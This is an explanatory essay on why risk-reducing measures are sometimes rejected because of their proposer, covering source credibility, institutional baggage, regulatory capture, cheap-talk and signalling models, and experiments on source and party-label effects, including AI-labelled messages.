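# When Safety Measures Fail Because of Who Proposes Them

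## What it means for a measure to fail because of its proposer

Governments, companies and public agencies often propose measures to reduce a risk, and the people who must accept those measures judge the proposer as well as the proposal. Sometimes the proposer's identity seems to decide whether a measure is accepted. On 28 July 2003, two US senators held a press conference against a Pentagon research project, a market on which traders would bet on political events in the Middle East, including terrorist attacks. Newspapers denounced it the next day and the Pentagon cancelled it the same day, according to *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (2004) by Meirowitz and Tucker. Robin Hanson, an economist on the project, wrote that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were correct between the press conference and the cancellation. The market belonged to an office under John Poindexter,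 a central figure in the Iran-contra scandal of the 1980s, but he was not leading that office when Hanson's team bid for the work, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003).

The measure may have failed quickly because it was a bad idea, or it may have been a defensible idea that failed because the wrong office proposed it. Both accounts fit these events about equally well, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

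The source effect is the change in how people judge a proposal when only its stated source changes. Experimenters isolate it by showing different people the same text under different names. In an early version of this experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951) controlled the source and recorded each subject's opinion without reference to the source. Credible sources usually persuade better, but *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, also reports conditions under which high credibility is a liability.

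A measure fails because of its proposer if the same measure would have succeeded had someone else proposed it. This is a stronger claim than saying that there was a source effect. A small source effect can defeat a bill that loses by two votes, while a large one may not stop a measure that nearly everyone wants.

### Three routes to rejection

The most familiar reason a proposer causes a measure to fail is low credibility. Credibility is how far an audience believes a source. Since the work of Carl Hovland's group at Yale in the 1950s, psychologists have divided it into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. Crano and Riffat, in *The Demise of Trust*, describe expertise as the perceived capacity to produce valid information. Trustworthiness concerns whether the source wants to inform people or to gain something by persuading them. They add that audiences generally find a source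 less credible when it stands to benefit from their agreement, however expert it is.

A body can therefore have expertise without being trusted. Scientists are a mild example. *‘Follow the science’*, an article on trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic, cites studies in which people rate scientists' competence above their benevolence or integrity. *They never appear on TV* quotes an earlier American survey in which people saw scientists and engineers as competent but cold, and so respected them without necessarily trusting them. In *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, perceived competence raised trust by about the same amount in every occupation, while perceived morality mattered more in occupations that work on contentious public questions. Most measures that restrict or monitor people are contentious, so a proposer with excellent engineers but doubtful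 motives starts at a disadvantage.

Surveys often blur the distinction between a proposer's motives and its ability. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked respondents whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and separately whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. It then averaged the answers, together with a general trust item, into a single score. Someone who thinks AI developers are capable but greedy can therefore get the same score as someone who thinks they are well-meaning but unable to control their systems. These two people would probably react quite differently to a safety rule that a developer had drafted.

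The wording of the question can reverse the ranking of institutions. Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company, published a survey of 51,993 Americans in which 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked who can be trusted to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who said no from the share who said yes. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. Neither figure measures perceived expertise, and "the public distrusts AI companies" is too coarse to predict how a particular proposal will fare.

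A measure can also fail because a name, logo or image turns people against it before they reach its content. The standard example is the logo of Poindexter's Information Awareness Office, which showed an eye in a pyramid casting a ray across the globe. The magazine Reason remarked that for playing on the fears of paranoiacs "you couldn't do much better". A logo reveals almost nothing about what a piece of software does, though it may reveal a little about the judgement of the people who approved it. Government Executive's *The Logo That Took Down DARPA's Information Awareness Office* (2015) blames the logo in its headline, but the dates don't fit that explanation well. The office had switched to a more subdued emblem by December 2002, according to Reason's *Liber IAO* (2002), and the Senate did not vote to cut its funding until the following summer.

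The remaining route is institutional baggage, meaning the past conduct and conflicting duties that an audience associates with an institution. An agency that must both protect communications and intercept them carries baggage from its conflicting duties, even if it has never misused anything. Baggage from past conduct can also harm people who had no part in that conduct. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, hoping to collect DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The *Guardian* exposed the ruse that July, and the Pakistani Taliban used the story in propaganda against vaccines and the health workers who gave them, most of whom had no connection with the CIA. The vaccines had not changed, but *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates that vaccination rates then fell by 23% to 39% in districts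 with high support for Islamist parties (the 90th percentile) relative to districts with low support (the 10th).

People who distrust a measure because it was proposed by the industry it would regulate usually call their concern regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the regulated industry for its own benefit. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for it. A critic must give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a firm benefits from a rule or advocates for it is not enough.

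One of Carpenter and Moss's examples concerns US limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they valued the rule because its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or public support could equally explain why the rule remained unchanged. They think observers diagnose capture far too readily. They also distinguish weak capture, in which industry influence makes a rule worse but the rule is still better than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or wholly replaced. Proving capture is therefore not enough to show that a measure should fail.

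### What "technically sound" covers

Defenders of a rejected measure tend to call it technically sound. That phrase conflates three questions, and a measure can do well on one but not another.

- Does the mechanism work as its designers specified?
- Does it reduce the risk once people use it in the real setting?
- Do its safeguards bind whoever runs it?

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, showed how the first two can differ in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It found that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of records, had helped companies spot consumer fraud but was less helpful against terrorism. Investigators know so little about which patterns indicate terrorist activity that a program can run without a fault and still have nothing reliable to look for.

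Whether safeguards bind depends on who holds the data, who can inspect them, what happens to an official who breaks the rules, and whether the next government can quietly change those rules. No laboratory test of the mechanism can answer these questions, and the answers may change after launch. The council wanted agencies to assess the effectiveness, lawfulness and privacy impact of such programmes, including classified ones, before starting them and regularly afterwards, according to the news release that beSpacific reproduced.

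The proposer's record is relevant even when the engineering is beyond dispute. If an agency has broken similar limits before, or has a standing duty that conflicts with them, that is a reason to doubt that it will keep the limits it now offers. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the arithmetic in the agency's design, which outsiders can check if the agency publishes it.

The Pakistani case contains both kinds of inference. A parent who heard about the ruse learned that a person offering vaccines at the door might be working for an intelligence service, which bears directly on whether the campaign's staff keep to their stated purpose. The Taliban also claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslim girls. The ruse was no evidence for that claim, because it had no bearing on what a vaccine does in the body. Yet in a summary for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann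 report that vaccination fell further among girls than among boys, which suggests that some parents believed the sterilisation story and that their well-founded doubt about the vaccinators had strengthened this false belief about the vaccine.

### Comparing one measure under two proposers

The best evidence that a proposer mattered comes from a same-measure comparison, which examines how one measure fares under two proposers while its content is held as constant as possible. In a survey experiment, the researcher can change only the proposer's name. Historical cases rarely allow this, because a new proposer tends to bring a new budget, new legal powers and new staff.

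Even an experiment can fail to separate a measure's proposer from its content. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. This is a survey experiment that randomly varies several features of an option to measure how each affects choice. On average, respondents preferred AI rules under government authority to rules under private authority. The preference was clear for AI in policing, but respondents had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. However, the experiment varied who would hold authority over the rules, which is part of a rule's content. A respondent may reasonably think that a limit a ministry enforces differs from one a company enforces on itself. The result therefore mixes any dislike of companies with a judgement about whose safeguards would hold.

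Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann had no experiment, so they used household survey data. They compared children born before the ruse was exposed with children born after, then compared that difference between districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. A nationwide change, such as a general vaccine shortage, should have affected both kinds of district. They found no sign that the districts were already diverging before the exposure. They also checked whether the state had offered fewer vaccinations where support for Islamist parties was high, and found no difference in the number of campaigns, the number of children targeted or the availability of clinics. These checks make loss of trust the most likely explanation. They do not separate the effect of the CIA's ruse from the effect of the Taliban's use of it, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann say the combination produced the result.

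For a failed policy the list of rival explanations is longer, and each leaves different traces.

- The measure had a real flaw. Critics with no quarrel with the proposer find the same defect, and the defect is still there when somebody else takes the measure up.
- It cost too much. Objections follow the price, and a cheaper version from the same proposer does better.
- Few people wanted it. Take-up stays low even where the public trusts the provider.
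- Firms that stood to lose money organised against it, and would have done so whoever had proposed it.
- The timing was bad. An election, a budget fight or a scandal elsewhere got in the way, and the same proposer succeeds later with much the same text.

These causes can work together, which makes them harder to tell apart. People who distrust a proposer examine the measure more closely, and can find real flaws they would have missed had it come from someone they trusted. The proposer's identity then contributed to the measure's failure, even though the people who rejected it were right about the flaws.

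The usual examples are the Clipper chip (an encryption chip with built-in government access, which the White House announced in 1993), US cryptography standards, the surveillance research programme Total Information Awareness and the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic. People discuss these cases because they failed or disappointed, so they cannot show how often the proposer matters. If distrusted bodies had proposed a hundred safety measures in the same decades, the famous failures would look the same whether ninety of those measures had passed without fuss or ninety had collapsed.

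Failed measures also make it easy to blame the proposer, because every measure had one and nearly every proposer had enemies. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll on a similar problem in research on regulatory capture, where a search for winners is virtually certain to find some because every regulation redistributes income. Estimating how often measures fail because of their proposer would require also looking at the measures that distrusted bodies got through and those that trusted bodies lost. The failures are still useful for a narrower purpose, since they left records of who objected, to which feature, in what order, and whether the objections stopped when the feature or the proposer changed.

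## When the proposer's identity is evidence about the proposal

Who proposes a measure can be evidence about whether it is good, even though the measure works or fails regardless of who proposes it. Few people can examine an encryption chip or audit a surveillance programme, but they know that someone chose to propose it, and they may know roughly what the proposer wants. If a proposer tends to put forward good measures and hold back bad ones, its choice to propose something is evidence that the thing is good. The audience learns almost nothing from that choice if the proposer would have put the measure forward whether or not it was good.

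### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose that, before hearing who is behind a measure, the audience thinks it has a 60% chance of being good. A disinterested proposer puts forward 90% of good measures and, by mistake, 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 possible measures, 60 are good and it proposes 54 of them, while 40 are bad and it proposes 8. So 54 of the 62 measures it proposes, or 87%, are good.

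Suppose that 60 of 100 possible measures are good and 40 are bad. A self-interested proposer gains from a measure whether or not the public does, so it proposes, say, 90% of the good measures and 80% of the bad ones. That makes 54 good proposals and 32 bad ones, so each proposal has a 63% chance of being good. A proposer acting against its own interest proposes few measures of either kind, say 30% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, and 96% of what it proposes is good.

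| Proposer | Good measures it puts forward | Bad measures it puts forward | Chance that its proposal is good | Chance after the proposal passes an independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 20% | 87% | 98% |
| Self-interested | 90% | 80% | 63% | 94% |
| Acting against its interest | 30% | 2% | 96% | over 99% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. An audience that wants to be at least 75% sure before accepting a measure will accept this one from the disinterested proposer and reject it from the self-interested one. The measure then fails because of who proposed it, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

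The self-interested proposer's 63% is still slightly above the audience's starting 60%, so a proposal made out of ordinary self-interest is weak evidence in a measure's favour. For the probability to fall, the proposer would have to put forward a larger share of the bad measures than of the good ones. If it proposed 50% of the good and 80% of the bad, for example, the audience should end at 48%. People who think worse of a measure because a particular company proposed it are therefore accusing the company of favouring bad measures, which is more serious than wanting to make money.

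The last column of the table adds a test that passes 95% of good measures and 10% of bad ones. The test narrows the gap between the disinterested and the self-interested proposer from 24 percentage points to about 4, so there is little reason to care who proposed a measure once it has been checked.

This works only if the test is independent. If the self-interested proposer can choose a lenient tester who passes 60% of bad measures, a pass raises the probability that the measure is good to only 73%. The test also has to cover the feature in doubt, which may be the safeguards rather than the mechanism.

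### How much a biased proposer can communicate

The proposers in this example follow fixed habits. Real proposers know that the audience will discount what they say, and can choose their words accordingly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an audience can learn from such a speaker through cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that the audience cannot check directly.

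A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest version. A single number, t, represents the relevant facts and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose t is the amount of surveillance that a threat justifies. A security agency observes t and sends a message to a legislature, which then chooses a level of surveillance, y. The legislature wants y to equal t, and its loss is the square of the difference. The agency wants y to equal t + b, where b is its bias, and the legislature knows b.

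Full honesty cannot last under these conditions. If the legislature believed every report, an agency with a bias of 0.05 that observed 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the level it wanted. The legislature would soon stop taking its reports at face value.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the agency says only whether the threat is low or high, with a cut-off at t₁. The legislature then chooses the midpoint of the range reported, which is t₁/2 for "low" and (1 + t₁)/2 for "high". The agency will follow this rule only if it is indifferent between the two words when the threat is exactly at the cut-off. Its preferred level there, t₁ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the legislature's two responses, which gives t₁ = 1/2 − 2b. With a bias of 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and the agency can no longer send an informative message.

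With more messages, the same condition at each cut-off makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. All the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For a bias of 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the agency can use at most three. For a bias of 0.25, it equals 1 with two messages, so the agency can't use two distinct messages.

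At a bias of 0.05, the three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The agency can be quite exact when the country needs little surveillance, but when the country needs a lot, it can only report that the need falls in the top range, which covers more than half the scale. A biased proposer is therefore least informative when it argues in the direction of its bias.

The agency also loses from this. The legislature always responds with its best estimate, so the agency cannot raise the average level of surveillance by exaggerating. Both would do better with more precise messages. A proposer with a conflict of interest therefore has a selfish reason to reduce the conflict or find a way to prove what it says.

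Economists also describe an outcome called babbling, in which the legislature ignores every message and the agency therefore has no reason to put any information into them. Neither side can change this alone. Because babbling can happen at any level of bias, people ignoring an institution is poor evidence that its interests differ greatly from theirs.

The legislature in this model knows the bias exactly, which real audiences rarely do. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a variant by Morgan and Stocken in which the audience is unsure of the bias. A sender who shares the audience's preferences can report the facts perfectly when t is low enough. High values of t are harder to convey, presumably because a biased sender would also want the audience to believe them. An honest agency may therefore struggle to get a serious warning across because a dishonest one would give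 the same warning.

### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

If a biased adviser is least informative when arguing for what it wants, it should be most informative when arguing for the opposite. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that a rational person using imperfect advice can sometimes reasonably seek out advice that favours their existing view, even when it is no easier to get than other advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of the harm a proposal could do, and that a neutral adviser cannot give the same warning.

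Some more invented numbers show why. A minister is 60% sure that a plan is good and will drop it only if that figure falls below 10%. One adviser is an enthusiast who endorses 99% of good plans and 70% of bad ones. The other is neutral and endorses 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. If the neutral adviser objects, the minister's confidence falls to 27% and the plan goes ahead. If the enthusiast objects, it falls to 5% and the minister drops the plan. Only the enthusiast can change this minister's decision, even though the neutral adviser judges plans correctly more often.

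The result depends on how committed the minister already is. A minister who would drop the plan at anything below 50% should ask the neutral adviser. Later work has found other conditions that affect which adviser is better. *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, by Evans and Reiche, compares advisers biased toward the decision maker's initial choice with advisers biased against it. When only coarse information is available, the opposing adviser is better because that adviser gathers more of it on average. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) find that a leader faces a trade-off between an adviser with similar views but poor information and a more biased adviser with better information. A public that dismisses an expert agency because of its motives faces much the same trade-off, since it loses the agency's expertise along with its bias.

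### Why a policy may need an unlikely sponsor

A politician who proposes a policy may have to carry it out, while an adviser only recommends, so the politician's proposal is harder to fake. Economists call such an act a costly signal if an insincere person would find it not worth imitating. Their standard example is a university degree, from which employers can infer something about ability because studying is harder for some people than for others.

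*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) uses signalling to explain why leaders sometimes carry out policies that they or their parties had long opposed. Richard Nixon had a long anti-communist record when he opened relations with the People's Republic of China. Menachem Begin spent ten years opposing the exchange of land for peace and then gave up the whole Sinai peninsula for a treaty with Egypt. In Argentina, Carlos Menem introduced market reforms although he led the Peronists, a populist party.

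The 1995 working paper by Cukierman and Tommasi includes a version in which voters decide by referendum. A left-wing leader can propose a left-wing policy, a right-wing policy or no change, and only the leader knows which is best for the majority. The left-wing policy is best with probability p, the right-wing policy with the same probability, and the status quo otherwise. The leader leans far enough left to propose the left-wing policy even when the status quo would be better for most people, but still proposes the right-wing policy when that is best for the majority.

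Voters understand all this, so if the left-wing leader proposes the right-wing policy, they can be certain that circumstances call for it, and they vote yes. If the same leader proposes the left-wing policy, the chance that circumstances call for it is only p/(1 − p). With p at 20%, this chance is 25%, so they vote no, as they do whenever p is below one third.

Sometimes circumstances do call for the left-wing policy. The left-wing leader then proposes it honestly and loses, while a right-wing leader could have won with the same policy and the same voters. Every voter reasons correctly, yet a sound measure fails because of who proposed it. Cukierman and Tommasi compare this to crying wolf. They conclude that credibility depends on the combination of policymaker and policy, so a government may be highly credible on one measure and hardly credible on another.

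Cukierman and Tommasi's explanation applies best to large, infrequent changes that need majority support and whose results will appear only after people have voted. In a version of their model with elections, right-wing parties still carry out most moderate right-wing policies, but the more extreme ones need an unlikely sponsor. They also acknowledge that Margaret Thatcher is a clear exception, since she privatised on a large scale and had never opposed it.

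*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) describes another limit. It separates issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, where agreement is impossible. An unlikely sponsor can persuade people that the facts favour a policy, but this doesn't address the objection of someone who thinks a form of surveillance is wrong however well it works.

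### How an audience can stay uninformed

In the worked example, a passed test narrowed the gap between proposers the most, but the audience had to hear about the result and believe it. Most people would learn of such a test from the news. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2016) presents a model in which voters can remain uninformed even though the journalist reporting to them knows all the facts.

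In the model, two interest groups want opposite policies, and the scientific evidence is either ambiguous or clearly favours one side. When it is clear, the losing side can pay for a counterclaim, perhaps by funding research or finding a credentialed expert. Voters cannot tell this claim from a fact, but journalists can. Some journalists are captured, meaning that they always report one side whatever the evidence, and readers will pay less for the work of anyone they suspect of this. An honest journalist can clear herself of suspicion by printing the counterclaim next to the facts, because a captured journalist never reports both sides. Readers who see both cannot tell which is true, so they stay at 50–50.

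Whether this happens depends on what the counterclaim costs. Confusing the voters moves policy from the losing group's worst outcome to the halfway point. If moving policy all the way would be worth v to the group, the counterclaim is worth v/2. If nearly all journalists care about their reputations in this way, the group will pay whenever the counterclaim costs less than v/2, and the voters will learn nothing. Better science then widens the gap between what voters could have known and what they do know.

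Shapiro's main case is climate change. He cites a study of US television news from 1995 to 2004 in which 69% of broadcasts on human-caused climate change gave roughly equal attention to competing views, although scientists had largely agreed by then. He also notes that the New York Times routinely quoted the Tobacco Institute, an industry body, on smoking and cancer until 1979. He calls his evidence only suggestive and says the basic model goes too far, since the public did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer. The model still helps explain why such learning is slow.

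The same thing can happen to a safety measure. An independent test should raise public confidence in the self-interested proposer's measure from 63% to 94%. But confidence may stay close to 63% if opponents can buy a contrary test that the public cannot distinguish from the real one, and reporters give the two equal space. A proposer can buy a favourable test just as easily, so the public has some reason to be cautious about both.

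Shapiro suggests that journalists reveal their political leanings, which many newsrooms forbid. Readers who know that a journalist votes Republican will not suspect that environmental groups have captured her when she reports that climate change is real, so she can leave out the counterclaim. This is the same point Calvert makes about biased advisers, and it has the same limitation, which is that disclosure helps most when the facts go against the journalist's side.

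### Where the reasoning breaks

An audience can discount a proposal for its proposer's motives only as accurately as it judges those motives. People who mistake a disinterested agency for a self-interested one will stop at 63% when they should be at 87%. The opposite error is also easy to make. A large firm that asks for costly regulation appears to be acting against its interest, which would justify 96%. But if the rule would cost its smaller rivals more, as Viscusi suspected of the limits on cotton dust, the firm's support justifies no more than the 63% for any self-interested proposer.

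Even an accurate estimate of the bias can mislead people when a proposer stays silent. According to *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), a decision maker who knows that an expert is biased will tend to interpret the expert's silence as bad news. Sometimes the expert is silent only because they lack information, and the decision maker then makes a worse choice than they would have made without knowing about the bias. An agency that has not yet collected data on a measure's effects could easily seem to be hiding those effects.

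Audiences can also count the same suspicion twice. In the worked example, the assumption that the self-interested proposer would put forward 80% of bad measures already accounts for the suspicion. Someone who also cuts the starting estimate from 60% to 40% because of who the proposer is will end at 43% instead of 63%. Public debate encourages this mistake because ten critics who all object to one conflict of interest may seem to have given ten reasons for doubt when they have given one. Cutting the starting estimate is fair if there is a separate reason for it, such as a record of faulty engineering.

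The remaining error is to go on discounting a measure after independent people have checked it. A sceptic who stays at 63% after a sound test is ignoring stronger evidence than the proposer's identity. Outside the laboratory, this error can be hard to recognise. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes voters who like a favoured candidate more after hearing something bad about them, and shows that this seemingly irrational response can also arise in a model of rational decision making. People who reject a measure after it passes a test may likewise have a good reason, for instance that the proposer paid the tester or that the test left out the feature they object to. Their objection is then about the test, and a better test could answer it.

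## What experiments show about the effect of a source

Experiments have found different results on how much people discount a proposal because of who made it. In some, the name attached to a proposal reversed people's preferences, and in others it made no detectable difference.

### Credible and non-credible sources

Hovland and Weiss ran their 1951 experiment on Yale history students, who first gave their opinions on current controversies and rated the trustworthiness of a long list of sources. Five days later the students read four short articles, each with an author or periodical named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. In some booklets its named source was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and in others it was the Soviet newspaper Pravda. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had said the same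 of Pravda.

The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. After subtracting those who moved the other way, 23.0% of readers moved toward the article's position when the source was credible, compared with 6.6% when it was not. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly. They therefore remembered what the distrusted sources said but were less likely to accept their conclusions.

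The effect varied widely by topic. The credible source's advantage was 36 percentage points on submarines and 27 on a steel shortage. It was only 9 on antihistamines, although the gap in trust between the sources was nearly as wide as on submarines. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist persuaded slightly more readers than Fortune magazine did. Each figure comes from about 30 readers per source, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

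Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Net agreement had fallen to about 12% for the credible sources and risen to about 14% for the others. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source. Psychologists call the rise for distrusted sources the sleeper effect, and it has been hard to reproduce. Seven later replications, with 656 people in total, did not find it. Agreement with credible sources did decline in them when people were unprepared to argue back. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish a true sleeper effect from a relative one, in which the gap narrows mainly because the credible source loses its early advantage.

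Time is unlikely to solve a distrusted agency's problem. Hovland and Weiss chose sources that could plausibly have taken either side, and they expected no sleeper effect on issues that people cannot think about without recalling who takes which side. A government programme usually carries its sponsor's name for as long as it lasts, and its opponents have good reason to repeat that name.

### Offers from an adversary

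Reactive devaluation is the tendency to rate an offer lower because an adversary made it. Ross and Stillinger described it in 1991 as an obstacle to settling disputes. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) tested it with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan lower when told it was Palestinian than when told it was their own government's. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

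People can also devalue a proposal because it comes from a domestic opponent. When a proposal was attributed to the Israeli government, which was dovish at the time, Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians.

An adversary's reaction to a proposal can affect people's opinion of it even when the adversary did not write it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read about a concession their own side had offered. Their opinion of it depended on whether the news report said the opponents had accepted or rejected it.

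### Party labels and policy content

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen compared the effect of a policy's source with the effect of its content. He gave strongly partisan American students a news report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month for at most 18 months and offered few extras. The report said either that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan, or the reverse.

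In Cohen's first study, of 79 students, liberals gave an average rating of 5.46 out of 7 to a plan that Democrats supported and 3.15 to one that Democrats opposed, on a scale starting at 1. Conservatives gave 5.49 to a plan that Republicans supported and 2.69 to one that Republicans opposed. The plan's generosity did not significantly affect the divide between liberals and conservatives.

In a second study, 54 liberal students preferred the generous plan to the stringent one when neither had a party label, by 4.75 to 3.31, so they could tell the plans apart. When the stringent plan had Democratic support and the generous one had Republican support, the students preferred the stringent plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. A third study found a similar reversal among conservatives. Yet students in the first two studies said that party positions had affected them less than the details of the plan.

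The labels in these studies came with quotations from politicians, so part of the effect may have come from the politicians' arguments. Cohen therefore gave 29 liberals the generous plan without quotations. Its average rating was 5.20 with no label and 4.07 when the report said that Democrats opposed it. Other researchers have found voters following their party against its usual ideology. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* describes work by Barber and Pope (2019) in which the president's position moved partisans in either a liberal or conservative direction.

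Larger experiments have often found that content matters more. The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011) describes two of them, in which American adults read a news article about expanding or cutting Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Ten of the article's 16 paragraphs varied with the policy, compared with only one or two in Cohen's reports. The appendix also converts earlier results into a common measure, the shift in average opinion as a percentage of the scale. Two earlier experiments, by Berinsky (2009) and Arceneaux (2008), fall between these extremes.

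| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Shift from changing the content | Shift from changing the party label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 28 to 79 students in each study | Welfare plans | 15–21% | 25–43% |
| *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* | 2,473 and 3,713 US adults | Medicaid changes | 21–28% | 9–11% |
| Berinsky | 4,019 US adults | Military intervention in South Korea | 5–12% | 12–22% |
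| Arceneaux | 1,126 US adults | An election candidate | 4% or 28%, depending on the issue | 17% or 27%, depending on the issue |

People do not always turn against what the other party supports. Hertz (2021) replicated an experiment by Fowler and Howell and found that partisans moved toward positions held by leaders of either party. Hertz calls the original finding somewhat at odds with earlier research.

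### Recent experiments with small or no effects

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 2,142 Americans to test the effects of both the source and the message. Four groups read a short text about AI's effect on the environment, either positive or negative, from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing.

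Respondents then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With that many comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

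*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist an argument they know a machine wrote. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more.

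That interval rules out a large penalty for AI authorship, but it allows a loss of nearly 3 points, about 30% of the average effect. Older readers responded less to the AI label than to the human one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) also cites an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which an AI label reduced persuasion, so whether such labels matter remains an open question.

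### What may reconcile the results

The sources in the two 2025 experiments were not hostile to anyone, unlike Pravda in 1951 or the opposing side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Brodeur and colleagues compared a scientist reporting findings with a journalist reporting scientists' findings, so both messengers relied on science and neither had an obvious stake. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human as experts. Neither team tested a source with a financial stake, such as the AI executives whose warnings researchers have discussed with focus groups.

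What people know about a measure also affects how much they rely on its source. Chaiken (1980) contrasted people who work through an argument in detail with people who rely on simple rules, such as trusting experts. Cohen's conservatives reported reading just as closely when they saw party labels and remembered about as many details, which suggests that laziness does not explain source effects. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway tested the effects of effort and information separately. In two large experiments, information about a policy weakened the influence of party labels, while effortful thinking alone did not. A proposer who wants people to judge a measure on its merits should therefore explain it, since asking them to think harder is unlikely to help.

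General knowledge of a subject may not reduce the effect of a source. Cohen's labels influenced students who said they knew a lot about welfare as much as those who said they knew little. But a lack of knowledge is not enough to produce this effect. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had discussed, and the labels they used had no clear effect.

Unlike Cohen's labels, those labels also didn't indicate what readers' own group thought. Cohen had also selected students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare. These differences may be why his effects were so large. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports similar responses from both sides across four preregistered experiments. A safety measure might therefore meet little resistance to its source until a party adopts or attacks it.

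### Bias or reasonable discount

Most of these experiments cannot show whether people were biased. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that rating a peace plan lower because it came from an adversary is not necessarily irrational. When people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. A peace plan's value depends on how both sides will interpret and carry out its terms, so even someone who has read the whole plan has reason to ask who wrote it. The hawks' suspicion of their own government is just as ambiguous, because they and the government wanted different things.

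Hovland and Weiss came closer to isolating bias when they asked readers whether the facts in the article justified the author's conclusion. Every reader of a given version had the same facts and conclusion, so the source named at the end should have mattered little. Among readers who already agreed with the article, 72% called the conclusion justified when the source was credible and 51% when it was not. Among the rest, the figures were 50% and 37%. Some readers may have answered no because they doubted the facts themselves, which would be legitimate, although the question was more about whether the conclusion followed from those facts.

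Cohen's results also suggest bias, for a different reason. Relying on one's party can be sensible, since its legislators may know more about welfare than a student does. But students who were consciously doing this could have said so, and these students attributed their views to the details of the plan. They do not seem to have known that their party was influencing them, so they could hardly have checked whether it deserved their trust.

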